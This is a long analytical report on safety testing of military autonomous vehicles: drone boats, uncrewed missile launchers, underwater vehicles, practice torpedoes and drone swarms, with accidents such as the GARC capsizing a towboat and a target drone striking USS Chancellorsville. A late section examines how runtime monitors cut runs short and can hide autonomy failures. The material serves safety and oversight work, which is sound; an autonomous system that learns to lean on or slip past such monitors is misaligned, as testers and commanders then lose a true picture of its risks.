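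The GARC sped away, swung back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The GARC then turned round and came back at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of another towboat steered between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third boat picked the man up. The episode lasted three minutes, and he escaped serious injury.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode, according to Manson. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson for the Navy command involved, who said the vehicle had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. The spokesperson did not answer a question about whether a person or a technical fault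 had sent it.

The 80-metre rule makes sense in open water, where a boat can comply with it by turning away. A tow rope is normally much shorter than 80 metres, so the GARC could not comply without dragging the towboat along. The team had relied on the lock to keep the rule switched off in harbour, but one mistaken message removed that protection.

The Navy command halted the activity for a safety stand-down and added procedures. Manson reports that the boats also gained a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and that rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. The button is a better safeguard than a second software lock because nobody can press it remotely. The button might not have helped the captain once the GARC was moving, since he could not take control of it. A stop button in the towboat and a tow hook that releases under load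 would address that problem.

The second accident took place in July, when one drone boat stalled during a Navy test and another hit its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software fault, Reuters reported. The moving boat went over the other's deck and landed back in the water. Saronic, a rival of BlackSea, had built one of the two boats. Video of the collision shows the moving boat hitting a wave and riding up just before impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

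There is little public evidence about the cause. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. That explanation is plausible, because one company can test its hull and another can test its software without either finding a fault in the messages between the boat and the software.

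After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Reuters did not report that the company's software had caused the collision, so the pause is weak evidence about who was at fault.

In July, stopping did not protect anyone because the stalled boat was in the way of the one still moving. When a boat breaks down, the team should stop every other drone that could reach it before anyone starts the repair.

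### Crews, escorts and empty ships

Larger vessels can carry a safety crew. In 2021 Nomad, a ship in the Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme, travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California. The U.S. Navy reported that the ship covered 98% of that distance in autonomous mode, with sailors commanding the mission from a control centre ashore. A skeleton crew stayed aboard for safety, according to Eckstein's *US Navy, Pentagon to test large unmanned ships in operationally relevant scenarios* (2021).

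The remaining 2% is about 88 nautical miles. Roughly half of that was the Panama Canal, which the ship passed through in manual mode. This was sensible because a canal leaves little room to stop or drift, but it means the trip provided no evidence about how the software handles a narrow, crowded channel. The percentage also doesn't measure how many times the crew prevented an accident, since taking over for one minute to avoid a tanker would hardly change it.

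Sea Hunter, a 40-metre vessel, began sea trials in 2016. Its early trials used a removable cabin for a safety crew. It later sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody permanently aboard, though people from an escort ship boarded briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. A trial with such visits can test whether the ship can run without a resident crew, but not whether its machinery can go weeks without being checked.

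DARPA's Defiant is a 180-foot ship designed with no space for people. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* records that in September 2025 Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to California in five days. It then took part in a refuelling trial with nobody aboard, using water instead of fuel. It also docked and left harbour several times under its own control. The ship sailed another 1,000 nautical miles before engineers spent the winter making it more reliable. In March 2026 its improved navigation and machinery software was going through final acceptance trials.

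Even Defiant seems to have had people aboard at first. TWZ's *Our Best Look At DARPA’s Defiant Uncrewed Surface Ship* points out a tent on the stern that would have sheltered people working there during initial tests. A temporary crew is a reasonable precaution for a first test, although without a bridge or cabins it has less to work with than Nomad's crew did.

DARPA designed Defiant to operate for up to a year without human intervention, and a five-day voyage is little evidence that it can. Without a crew, nobody can restart a stalled engine or put out a fire that the automatic system misses. If the ship breaks down 100 nautical miles from port, a tug travelling at 12 knots needs more than eight hours to reach it. In that time, the 240-tonne ship would drift about eight nautical miles at one knot. Planners can allow for this by keeping the route well clear of shores and busy shipping lanes,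 but the trial then tests the navigation software against less traffic.

Very small, slow boats need fewer safeguards. In 2025 a low, solar-powered boat called Lightfish crossed the Atlantic from South Carolina to Portugal while staff at NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre, monitored it around the clock. A light boat at walking pace is much less likely to injure anyone than a GARC at full speed, but it is hard for other sailors to see.

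The Navy now expects companies to bring it nearly finished vessels. Gassler told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that the Navy had learned enough from prototypes such as Overlord and Sea Hunter to buy from a competitive marketplace. In May the Navy selected seven companies for sea tests of medium-sized vessels and offered $15 million to each company whose vessel completed the test (U.S. Navy, 2026). Four months later it announced contracts with three companies for 30 vessels at around $40 million each, according to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026).

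A prize for finishing gives a company a reason to avoid reporting near misses and takeovers. The Navy can weaken that incentive by recording these events itself and by not counting a precautionary stop as a failure.

### Missile launches from uncrewed vessels

According to Manson, the leaders of Replicator, the Pentagon's drone-buying programme, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel when the GARC capsized the towboat in 2025. The Overlord programme had already launched an SM-6 missile from a much larger uncrewed vessel, the 59-metre converted supply ship Ranger. The Pentagon released a video of the launch in September 2021, and Janes reported that the test probably took place in late 2020.

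The Ranger video is good evidence that the ship could launch a missile, but it doesn't show who was in charge of the shot. Popular Science's *The US Navy launched a missile from a ghost ship. Wait, what?* called hitting a target the harder challenge, and asked when a person approves the target and whether that person can still decline the attack.

In July 2026 the Navy confirmed that a GARC had taken part in its first live-fire exercise, during the sinking of old warships off Hawaii. The boat targeted the empty hulk of the assault ship USS Peleliu. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32 confirmed that the division carried out the shot. This identifies the unit responsible, but not the person who gave permission to fire. The announcement came just over two weeks after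 American forces used three Saronic Corsair drone boats in an attack on an Iranian naval base.

During the same series of exercises, a Saildrone Surveyor, a 20-metre drone vessel with a sail, launched two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (Seapower Magazine, *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone USV*, 2026). Sensors in a carrier strike group supplied the data that guided the missiles (Szondy, *Sail-powered drone fires guided missiles in US Navy live-fire test*, 2026). The trial therefore mainly tested remote launching and data links, not the Surveyor's ability to find a target by itself.

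A launcher that relies on other ships' sensors may have no independent way to check the target area. If the data is ten seconds old, a fishing boat travelling at 20 knots has moved about 100 metres. The range needs its own recent view of that area and a person with authority to stop the launch, preferably someone other than the operator who wants to complete it.

The launcher's direction is also less predictable at sea. A boat that loses power turns with the wind and waves, so a fixed launcher could end up pointing at the chase boat. As on a ground robot, a no-fire sector has to be defined by compass direction. If a missile hangs, the boat should wait in an empty area, under tow if necessary.

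### Vehicles that radio cannot reach

Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within about a metre, so a submerged vehicle cannot receive a radio stop command or satellite navigation signals. The test team therefore has to set most of the vehicle's limits before the dive.

A maximum depth keeps the vehicle off the seabed and above its crush depth, and a minimum depth keeps it below ships' hulls. A timer that runs independently of the main software ends the dive after a set period. At 4 knots, a vehicle can travel 22 km through the water in three hours and 7.4 km in one. A one-hour limit makes the area easier to clear than a three-hour limit but prevents a test of long missions.

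An underwater geofence becomes less accurate as the dive goes on. Some vehicles measure their speed by bouncing sound off the seabed, and if the position error is 1% of the distance travelled, it reaches about 220 metres after 22 km. In water too deep for that method, the vehicle may be able to measure only its speed through the water. An unmeasured current of half a knot would then carry it 2.8 km off course in three hours.

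Tracking ranges locate submerged vehicles with hydrophones (underwater microphones) fixed to the seabed. The vehicle carries a pinger that emits sound at known times. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so a ping that arrives two seconds later came from about 3 km away. The distances from several hydrophones give the vehicle's position. The US Navy has such a range in the Tongue of the Ocean, a deep basin in the Bahamas. The shallow banks around most of the basin also limit where a stray vehicle can go.

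To stop a submerged vehicle, the team can send an acoustic abort, a coded sound that triggers a separate receiver to shut down the motor and release a weight. Noise can drown out the signal, and layers of warmer and colder water can bend it away from the vehicle. A cautious team therefore also programs the vehicle to surface if it receives no signal from the range for a set time.

Releasing the weight makes the vehicle light enough to float up without its motor. If an electromagnet holds the weight, a loss of power releases it. The weight must be heavy enough to compensate for a leak. A 20 kg lead weight provides about 18 kg of lift when it drops, so a vehicle that was neutrally buoyant before the emergency will stay down if it takes in more than about 18 litres of water.

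The ascent creates a new hazard because nobody is steering the vehicle. A vehicle that rises at half a metre per second takes ten minutes to surface from 300 metres, and a one-knot current moves it about 310 metres in that time. Boats have to stay outside a circle of that radius until the vehicle appears. A flashing light and a radio beacon help the recovery crew find it on the surface, and the pinger can guide a search if the vehicle sinks. The crew should approach a leaking vehicle slowly, since seawater can set fire to some lithium batteries.

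### Practice torpedoes

Navies have long tested one kind of autonomous underwater weapon, the homing torpedo, which searches for a target with its own sonar and steers towards it, often without further commands. For practice runs, crews replace the warhead with an exercise section that contains recording instruments, a pinger and a way to bring the torpedo to the surface. At the end of the run the motor stops, and many types drop lead weights and float until a boat or helicopter collects them.

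A torpedo without a warhead is much less destructive than an inert missile. A 230 kg torpedo at 40 knots has about 49 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 29 km/h. It could still damage a rudder or propeller, so when the target is a crewed submarine, the team keeps the torpedo and submarine at different depths. The torpedo can track the submarine and pass below it while the range measures how close it came, but the team doesn't observe the final approach and impact.

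Depth separation needs an automatic backup. If the torpedo must stay 60 metres below the submarine and a control fault makes it climb at 30 degrees at 40 knots, it crosses the gap in about six seconds. An acoustic abort signal from 5 km away takes 3.3 seconds to arrive, which leaves a person less than three seconds to notice the fault and respond. A pressure switch aboard the torpedo can cut the motor as soon as it rises above its permitted depth.

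The submarine that fires the torpedo needs protection too. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang sank after its last torpedo circled back and hit it. Many later torpedoes shut themselves down if they turn too far back towards the launch point. A torpedo can do this with a simple heading sensor, without recognising the submarine that fired it.

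## Testing swarms and other groups of vehicles

In a swarm, a group of vehicles that coordinate with each other while a person directs the group as a whole, any vehicle can hit any other. The number of pairs that could collide grows much faster than the group:

Pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A group of ten vehicles has 45 pairs that could collide, and a group of 100 has 4,950. Collisions won't necessarily increase in proportion, because most pairs are far apart at any moment, but the test team still needs a reason to believe that every pair will stay apart.

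### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

Suppose each of 100 drones has a containment unit that fails one time in 1,000 when needed, and jamming pushes all 100 towards the edge of the range. If the units fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5%

A unit that is reliable enough for one drone therefore leaves nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one drone in the group escapes. To bring the group's risk back to 1 in 1,000, each unit could fail no more than once in 100,000 emergencies. Testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that, by the method used earlier for geofences.

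The calculation assumes that the units fail independently, which is doubtful when all 100 run the same software. The table compares this assumption with the opposite extreme, in which every failure comes from a software fault that all the units share.

| | Independent failures | One shared software fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unit fails | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Three or more fail | 0.015% | 0.1% |
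| All 100 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A shared fault makes an escape less likely but much worse. The average is 0.1 escaped drones per emergency in both columns, so a calculation of expected casualties may not distinguish the two cases. The range should still treat them differently, because a patrol might deal with one stray drone but not with 100. The team could install separately written containment software in each half of the swarm. A fault in one program would then affect at most 50 drones, but engineers would have two programs to check.

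The Range Commanders Council's hourly casualty limit for drones can also fail to account for the number of drones in a group. If 100 drones each fly at the limit, an hour of testing carries as many expected casualties as the council allows among the public for a whole missile mission. A commander approving a swarm should therefore consider the risk of the whole event as well as the hourly figure.

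### Keeping the vehicles apart

OFFSET, a DARPA programme to develop swarms for infantry fighting in towns, provides the most detailed public evidence on separation. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the Northrop Grumman team's account, lists six trials between March 2018 and November 2021, one indoors and five outdoors. The last was held at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator there controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones for a team led by Raytheon BBN, and another controlled 174 vehicles for Northrop Grumman. The teams used Bluetooth beacons in place of weapons.

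Brown and Adams (2023) explain in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that the position estimates of the Raytheon team's vehicles could be off by up to 5 metres. In the worst case, two drones would be 10 metres closer than they appeared, yet the software required only 2 metres between them. The team's procedure was to keep vehicles 5 metres apart in the launch zone. In the air, the software gave each drone a random cruising height between 25 and 50 metres. This helps, but any two drones still have about a 15% chance of being within 2 metres of each other in height. Fixed height layers remove that overlap, except when a drone climbs or descends through a layer others are using.

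Launching in waves also spreads drones out, up to a point. In Brown and Adams' simulations of the Fort Campbell site, three waves produced shorter jams than one wave or six.

Northrop Grumman used ground robots, low-flying quadcopters and high-flying fixed-wing drones, which mostly operated at different heights. In one plan, the operator sent out the three types one minute apart and drew no-go zones around trees. Staff also stood around the site as safety spotters. Vehicles occasionally hit obstacles despite these precautions.

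Separate lanes are a stricter way to keep drones apart. If a team divides 100 drones into ten lanes of ten, only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs share a lane. The other pairs can meet only if a drone leaves its lane, so each lane needs its own boundaries and a buffer on both sides. These buffers take up much of the space on a small range.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

A safety operator who looks at each of 100 drones for one second sees any given drone only once every 100 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a drone covers a kilometre in that time, more than three times the width of the Fort Campbell site. One person can't watch a swarm this way, so software has to pick out the drones that need attention.

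Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. At the last OFFSET trial, they measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two swarm commanders, who took turns running missions through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated workload every five seconds from body sensors and other data. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

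This is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm through a mission, but much weaker evidence that one person can keep a swarm safe. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and neither could see the vehicles directly. The study measured how hard they were working but did not measure how quickly they would notice a drone heading for a spectator. Half an hour of overload could also matter a great deal if it came when several drones were in trouble.

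The headline ratio of 174 vehicles per operator also leaves out most of the staff. Northrop Grumman's single operator worked with a commander, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health, a field officer, and eight or nine people who handled logistics, deployment and safety. If all of them are counted, the ratio was about 14 vehicles per person.

No single ratio of drones to operators suits every test, because the manageable number depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*). The researchers showed 34 people short clips of simulated drones, one of which vanished, and asked what colour it had been. Adding two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. This suggests launching drones in small groups, so that the safety operator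 isn't suddenly watching many more of them. The result doesn't give a safe number for a test range, because real systems can often flag a missing drone automatically.

### Stopping one vehicle or all of them

A safety officer may need to stop one drone, several or the whole swarm. Stopping drones one at a time is precise but slow. If jamming sends ten astray and the officer takes five seconds to select and stop each one, the last flies on for 50 seconds and, at 10 metres per second, covers 500 metres.

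The Raytheon system let its commander stop a single vehicle, send it home, or end a tactic, the shared task that a group of vehicles was carrying out. Ending a tactic is a useful compromise when the danger comes from the task itself, such as a search area drawn too close to a road. It won't stop all the affected vehicles when a fault spans several tasks.

A group-wide stop is faster but creates dangers of its own.

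| What every drone does | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Cuts its motors | Many wrecks fall at once, some through lower layers |
| Lands where it is | Drones come down on roads, roofs or staff |
| Hovers | Batteries run down together, so all the drones soon need to land |
| Flies home | Drones crowd together over the landing area |

The crowding appeared in Brown and Adams' simulations even without an emergency. More drones began to block each other between 14 and 19 minutes into the mission, as they finished their tasks or ran low on battery and returned. A blocked drone had to hover, which drained its battery further. A mass return would probably be worse, because all the drones would turn back at once.

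A test team can keep drones from running out of power while they wait to land by limiting how many fly at once. If a landing area can take one drone every ten seconds, 100 drones need about 17 minutes to land, while the Raytheon team's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. With a five-minute reserve in each battery, 30 drones can safely land there. The team could bring down the lowest layer first, so that no drone has to descend through another layer.

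Sending each drone to its own holding point, as the monitor did at Edwards, works well for two, but 100 drones would need 100 points and routes that don't cross.

A group stop also has to reach every vehicle. The Raytheon team's drones lost contact when buildings came between them and the base station, so each needed its own safe routine. In the Northrop Grumman system, the operator could no longer command the swarm if the central program that assigned tasks failed. A range should therefore send the stop signal by a separate radio to a receiver that doesn't depend on that program. The range also has to guard against mistaken signals, since one that cuts the motors could bring down the whole swarm.

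Stopping one drone can create a new danger if the others carry on. The Raytheon system automatically passed a task to another drone when the first ran low on battery. If a swarm does the same after a safety stop, a second drone may fly into the danger that the officer stopped the first to avoid. Ground staff might not be able to prevent this. In one task-sharing program that Northrop Grumman tried, vehicles out of contact with the operator could take on work through their neighbours. The stop command therefore has to cancel the task as well as the flight. It also has to warn nearby drones to avoid the stopped one, since the drone boats off California failed to avoid a stopped boat in July 2025.

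### Perdix and Golden Horde

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, in what the Department of Defense called one of the world's largest micro-drone swarms. Each drone had a wingspan of 30 cm and weighed 290 grams, according to The Engineer's *US deploys biggest ever micro drone swarm*. The drones made decisions together, using what William Roper, who ran the office behind the test, called "one distributed brain", and adjusted their formation in flight.

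Any of the 5,253 pairs in a swarm of 103 drones could collide, but the harm from any one collision is small. The whole swarm weighed about 30 kg. At 25 metres per second, a Perdix has about 91 joules of energy, less than a quarter of the energy of the 500-gram dummy grenade dropped from 80 metres in the earlier example. It could still injure someone, and a jet engine could suck one in, so the launch aircraft need to get clear. Over empty desert, a range can let drones this light collide and observe the results.

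The Air Force's Golden Horde programme used much more dangerous vehicles, modified Small Diameter Bombs that shared information by radio and divided targets among themselves after release. Janes reported that the bombs could choose only from a set of approved "plays" and could not break their rules of engagement.

An F-16 dropped the first two Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs on 15 December 2020, according to AFRL (2021). McRell (2021), in *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*, gives the date as 13 December and the place as White Sands. The bombs detected a GPS jammer, but it was not the highest-priority target under their preloaded rules, so they identified two other targets. AFRL describes a ranking of targets, not a ban on attacking the jammer, though the test is sometimes taken as a case of weapons refusing a forbidden target.

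The bombs then missed both chosen targets. Staff had loaded the wrong software, so the new target positions never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a preset failsafe location instead. The failsafe worked because the range had chosen in advance where a bomb without new instructions would land. But both bombs had the same fault, so the result is closer to one successful trial of the failsafe than two. The error also shows that rules of engagement are only as dependable as the process for loading them, since a more serious loading error could have changed the rules themselves.

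The team fixed the fault, checked the new software in simulations that included the real hardware, and dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. AFRL (2021) reports that the bombs divided up several targets and struck at coordinated times. On 25 May two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent the bombs a new target during the flight (AFRL, 2021). A range that allows such updates needs an independent check that the new position is inside the cleared area, because one wrong message could redirect the whole group.

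The group grew from two bombs to four and then six, which raised the number of pairs from one to six and then 15. Each drop added something new, which kept the steps small but made it harder to tell which change caused a problem. The Air Force cancelled planned flights with networked decoys and moved much of the work into simulation.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented group trials of 2025 involved few vehicles. Boeing's June trial of the MQ-28 had two real aircraft, so only one pair could physically collide.

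Tests of larger groups have since included live weapons. In *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, Singsit (2026) reported in November that the Army had held a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and missiles. The French defence company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which lets one operator direct several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The published summaries of both trials give neither the number of vehicles nor the safeguards, so they show interest in swarms but not how safe the tests were.

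Live warheads make the range harder to clear after a group test. If each warhead has a 5% chance of failing to explode, a test with ten drones has about a 40% chance of leaving at least one unexploded warhead on the ground. Staff may not be able to count the explosions by ear when several drones strike together. To get a count before anyone walks onto the range, they need a camera on each target or a short gap between strikes. However, a gap removes the simultaneous attack that the team wanted to test.

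### Growing the group in stages

Many of these precautions keep the vehicles from interacting closely, and close interaction produces much of a group's behaviour. Drones in separate layers rarely have to avoid each other. Simulated drones can exchange messages with real ones, but in the Raytheon system they never blocked the real ones. A swarm of 130 real and 30 simulated drones has 12,720 pairs, but only the 8,385 pairs of real drones could physically collide. Flying this swarm tests the operator and the task-sharing software with 160 drones, but tests crowding with no more than 130.

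Tests with only a few drones can also miss problems that appear in larger groups. Suppose drones fly in a line, 10 metres apart, and each copies the movement of the one ahead but overshoots by 10%. If the first shifts by 1 metre, the tenth shifts by 2.4 metres, and the 26th by almost 11 metres, which is more than the gap between drones. The system would pass a test with ten drones but could cause a collision in a flight with 30.

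Growing a swarm in stages can reveal this kind of problem early if the team measures trends as well as collisions. With ten drones, analysts could see each correction growing by 10% from one drone to the next, predict trouble at around the 26th drone and fix the software before adding more. At each stage, they should change the number of drones or the spacing, but not both. They should also repeat earlier stages after a software update, since a small change in how each drone reacts can have a large effect on drones further down the line.

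A radio network may work well until it runs out of capacity, then delay every message at once. Northrop Grumman's team found the limits of its original network at the third outdoor OFFSET trial, in December 2019, and changed the network before flying larger swarms. Simulation can suggest which problems to look for. For one Fort Campbell mission, Brown and Adams' simulations predicted an average of 38 blockages at the start, and the real swarm had 31. The simulations were less accurate later, partly because they left out the mock enemies that sent many real drones home.

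A team can accept the most risk of collision when its vehicles are cheap. The Raytheon team's drones and robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so a collision between two of them destroyed at most about $7,800 of equipment. With staff under cover and the ground empty, a range can remove the lanes and let small drones fly close together to test how the coordination software handles crowded conditions. Larger aircraft turn more slowly and need more room, so testers have to work out the safe spacing again for each type.

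## What a safe test cannot show, and what to do about it

Safeguards that make a live test less dangerous also prevent some behaviour from occurring. For example, lanes stop the drones in a swarm from colliding, so the team learns little about how they behave when crowded together. The table lists five behaviours that a range normally excludes but that an autonomous weapon could show in war.

| Behaviour | Safeguard that excludes it | What testers see instead |
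|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target among real people | Empty hazard area | A choice between vehicles, dummies and target drones |
| Firing near friendly forces | No-fire sectors and minimum distances | Shots with nobody close to the line of fire |
| Acting after losing every link and monitor | Lost-link routine and termination system | A vehicle that returns, lands or crashes soon after its link fails |
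| Chasing a target past a boundary | Geofence | A turn that the geofence commanded |
| Manoeuvring at close range in a large group | Lanes, height layers and minimum separation | Vehicles that seldom get in each other's way |

With more space and money, a team can test some of what a safe test would otherwise leave out. A larger range lets a drone chase a truck for longer, and a team can afford to let cheap drones collide. But even on the largest range, it is unacceptable to give an unproven weapon a live round and let it choose between real people.

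The behaviours can also occur together. For example, a drone could lose its links while chasing a truck across a boundary and then fire near friendly soldiers, which would combine three of them. Even if a team found a safe way to test each of the five alone, 26 combinations of two or more would remain untested.

### Attacking a crewed warship

Warships provide the best-documented example of safety rules limiting what a test can show. A ship's combat system must detect an incoming missile, track it and shoot it down, sometimes within seconds. A realistic test would send a target that imitates the missile straight at the ship, but the US Navy does not allow this when sailors are aboard.

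The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat, has described these limits publicly. *DDG 51/AMDR/Aegis*, part of DOT&E's report for fiscal 2014, gives the minimum distance between a target and a crewed ship as about 1.5 nautical miles for subsonic targets and 5 for supersonic ones. Targets also had to fly a path offset to one side of the ship, which DOT&E considered unacceptably unrealistic. Because of similar restrictions, crewed ships could not be used to test eight of the nine missile attacks in the Navy's requirements for an upgrade to Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers.

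A target flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.5 nautical miles in 11 seconds, and one at 800 metres per second covers 5 nautical miles in just under 12 seconds. The rules therefore cut off roughly the last 11 seconds of an attack, when the ship's close-range weapons have to work. Shooting the target down earlier still leaves a danger because the wreckage keeps moving. Without drag, debris from a supersonic target hit 10 metres above the water would travel more than a kilometre before landing.

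In April 2021 the Pentagon's top testing official told a Senate subcommittee that safety limits still prevented tests of crewed ships against some anti-ship missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon ID's Gaps in Navy's Anti-Ship Missile Defense Programs* (2021).

### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

On 16 November 2013 a 13-foot BQM-74 target drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Point Mugu. NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* summarises the Navy's investigation. The control team flew the drone directly at the ship to exercise its defences, then commanded it to turn away, but it didn't turn.

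The control team knew that its system had malfunctioned several times that day, but went ahead without warning the ship. Aboard the cruiser, nobody raised the "rogue drone" alert, and the crew ignored the weapons system's recommendation to fire. The drone punched a three-foot hole in the hull and started a fire that gave two sailors minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million. Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015) calls the strike the most serious target-drone accident since 1983, when a drone hit the frigate Antrim and killed a civilian.

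The exercise relied on a turn command from a control system that had already failed that day. The backup was for the crew to shoot, which they did not expect to have to do. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that almost everyone involved thought a hit was extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence" made them slower to recognize the problem and respond.

The failure accidentally produced a more realistic test than the planned one. The weapons system identified a threat and recommended the right action, but the crew did not follow its advice. This is weak evidence of how the same crew would behave in war, because sailors in an exercise expect the target to turn away. But it shows that a test can mislead people about their own reactions as well as about the machine.

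DOT&E reported that the Navy responded with even stricter safety limits. These protected later crews but made tests on crewed ships less realistic still.

### A warship with nobody aboard

The Navy's main way around the problem is its Self-Defense Test Ship, the former destroyer Paul F. Foster, which has done this job since 2006. Staff control the ship and its defensive weapons remotely during an attack, so nobody is aboard and the Navy can send targets at it along realistic paths. GAO, which audits for Congress, reports in *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) that the ship was used heavily from 2018 to 2020 for tests of the Ford-class aircraft carrier and the Zumwalt-class destroyer.

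Analysts can also check simulations against the live attacks. Once a simulation reproduces the live results well enough, the Navy can use it to study attacks that it cannot afford or arrange live. DOT&E's *DDG 1000* describes simulation runs, completed in May 2025, that covered a wider set of attacks than the Zumwalt's live tests did.

Simulation alone would have missed some known faults. In 2011, live firings and tracking exercises exposed five errors in the Aegis software. Three contributed to one failed missile engagement, a fourth to another, and the fifth to several failed simulated engagements. The Navy's main Aegis simulation modelled the software as specified. DOT&E thought such a model was unlikely to reproduce coding errors, so it would make the ship look safer than it was. The simulation for USS San Antonio instead ran the ship's actual combat software. Developers of autonomous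 vehicles should also run the vehicle's actual software in simulation, using the exact version that will fly.

The test ship is nearly 50 years old. GAO's inspectors heard that low-pressure water had blown a hole in one tank during cleaning, and that errors in the remote-control system sometimes made operators lose part of their steering. The U.S. Navy had identified five old destroyers as possible replacements, but in October 2024 it decided to keep all five in the fleet. The Navy says the test ship will be available through fiscal 2028.

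Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they had no requirement for such a ship after fiscal 2029. Test officials disagreed, because missile threats keep changing, programmes often run late, and simulations still need live data. The test officials have the better case. GAO found that the requirement was missing largely because current tests should be finished by then and newer programmes were not far enough along to set one. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also says the Navy will need to replace the ship's capability.

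### Counting the runs that a monitor stopped

A test plan usually names the behaviours it excludes, but the runs that a safeguard cuts short are easier to overlook. Suppose the hypothetical scout drone makes 300 runs without a dangerous event. The method used earlier for crash rates then gives 95% confidence that the chance of such an event is below about 1% per run.

Now suppose a monitor stopped 60 of those runs early. Nobody saw how they would have ended. If all 60 would have ended badly, the true rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%.

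| Stopped runs that would have ended badly | Share of all 300 runs | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| 6 | 2% | 4% |
| 30 | 10% | 13% |
| All 60 | 20% | 24% |

Analysts can't solve this by dropping the 60 runs that the monitor stopped. The remaining 240 give an upper limit of about 1.2%, but only for situations in which the monitor detected nothing wrong. The 60 stopped runs matter most because they looked dangerous. Statisticians call this informative censoring, meaning that the reason for losing the data is connected to the result.

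The number of interventions matters even if the monitor stays on the drone in service. Suppose all 60 interventions were necessary and the monitor fails once in 100 emergencies. About one run in 500 would then end badly. A commander could not work this out from a report that gave only the 300 clean runs.

The team can reduce this uncertainty without repeating every stopped run. It could pick 20 of the 60 at random, recreate them in the middle of the range with a mock boundary, and let the software continue. If all 20 end safely, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of such cases would end badly. Since the monitor intervened in a fifth of the runs, this lowers the highest plausible share of all runs that would end badly from 20% to about 3%. If the team recreated all 60 and they all ended safely, that figure would fall to about 1%.

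### Whether monitors hide failures

The Department of Defense guidebook argues that monitors permit bolder tests. The objection is that a monitor keeps testers from seeing what the autonomy would have done, so the software's record looks better than it should. Both arguments are right, because the first is about monitored tests compared with unmonitored ones, and the second is about the software's record with a monitor compared with how it would have performed alone.

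Suppose a commander would keep a new drone 2 km from a no-go zone without a monitor but let it come within 200 metres with one. The monitored test lets the team observe 1.8 km of approach they would otherwise have missed. They still can't see what the drone would do in the last 200 metres, but the more cautious test would have excluded that stretch too. But if the team could instead fly the drone unmonitored towards a mock boundary on a large empty range, using the monitor would lose them the most informative part of the flight and show them nothing extra.

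The objection is also stronger when developers trained the software with a monitor, because the software may have come to depend on it, as some agents did in the docking experiment by Hamilton and colleagues. Incomplete reporting makes the problem worse. For example, officials have not published the number of automatic trips on the X-62A.

The guidebook's argument works better for movement than for targeting, because a monitor can measure a distance but can't reliably recognise a wrong target. Even the boldest tests run with a monitor therefore leave out the first behaviour in the table.

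A range can get most of the benefit and limit the damage by deciding in advance what each run will test. To test how the whole product performs, the team should have the monitor work as it will in service. To test what the autonomy does alone, the team needs runs in which the monitor does not intervene and another safeguard contains the drone.

### Recovering part of the missing evidence

The next table pairs each excluded behaviour with a safer test of part of it.

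| Behaviour | A safer test | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target among real people | The drone's camera and computer on a mast, with volunteers and no weapon | Disguise, panic and surrender in a real fight |
| Firing near friendly forces | Live rounds near remote-controlled vehicles and dummies with sensors | Soldiers who react and move |
| Acting after losing every link and monitor | Software cut off from both, with a separate termination receiver still working | Long missions far from the range |
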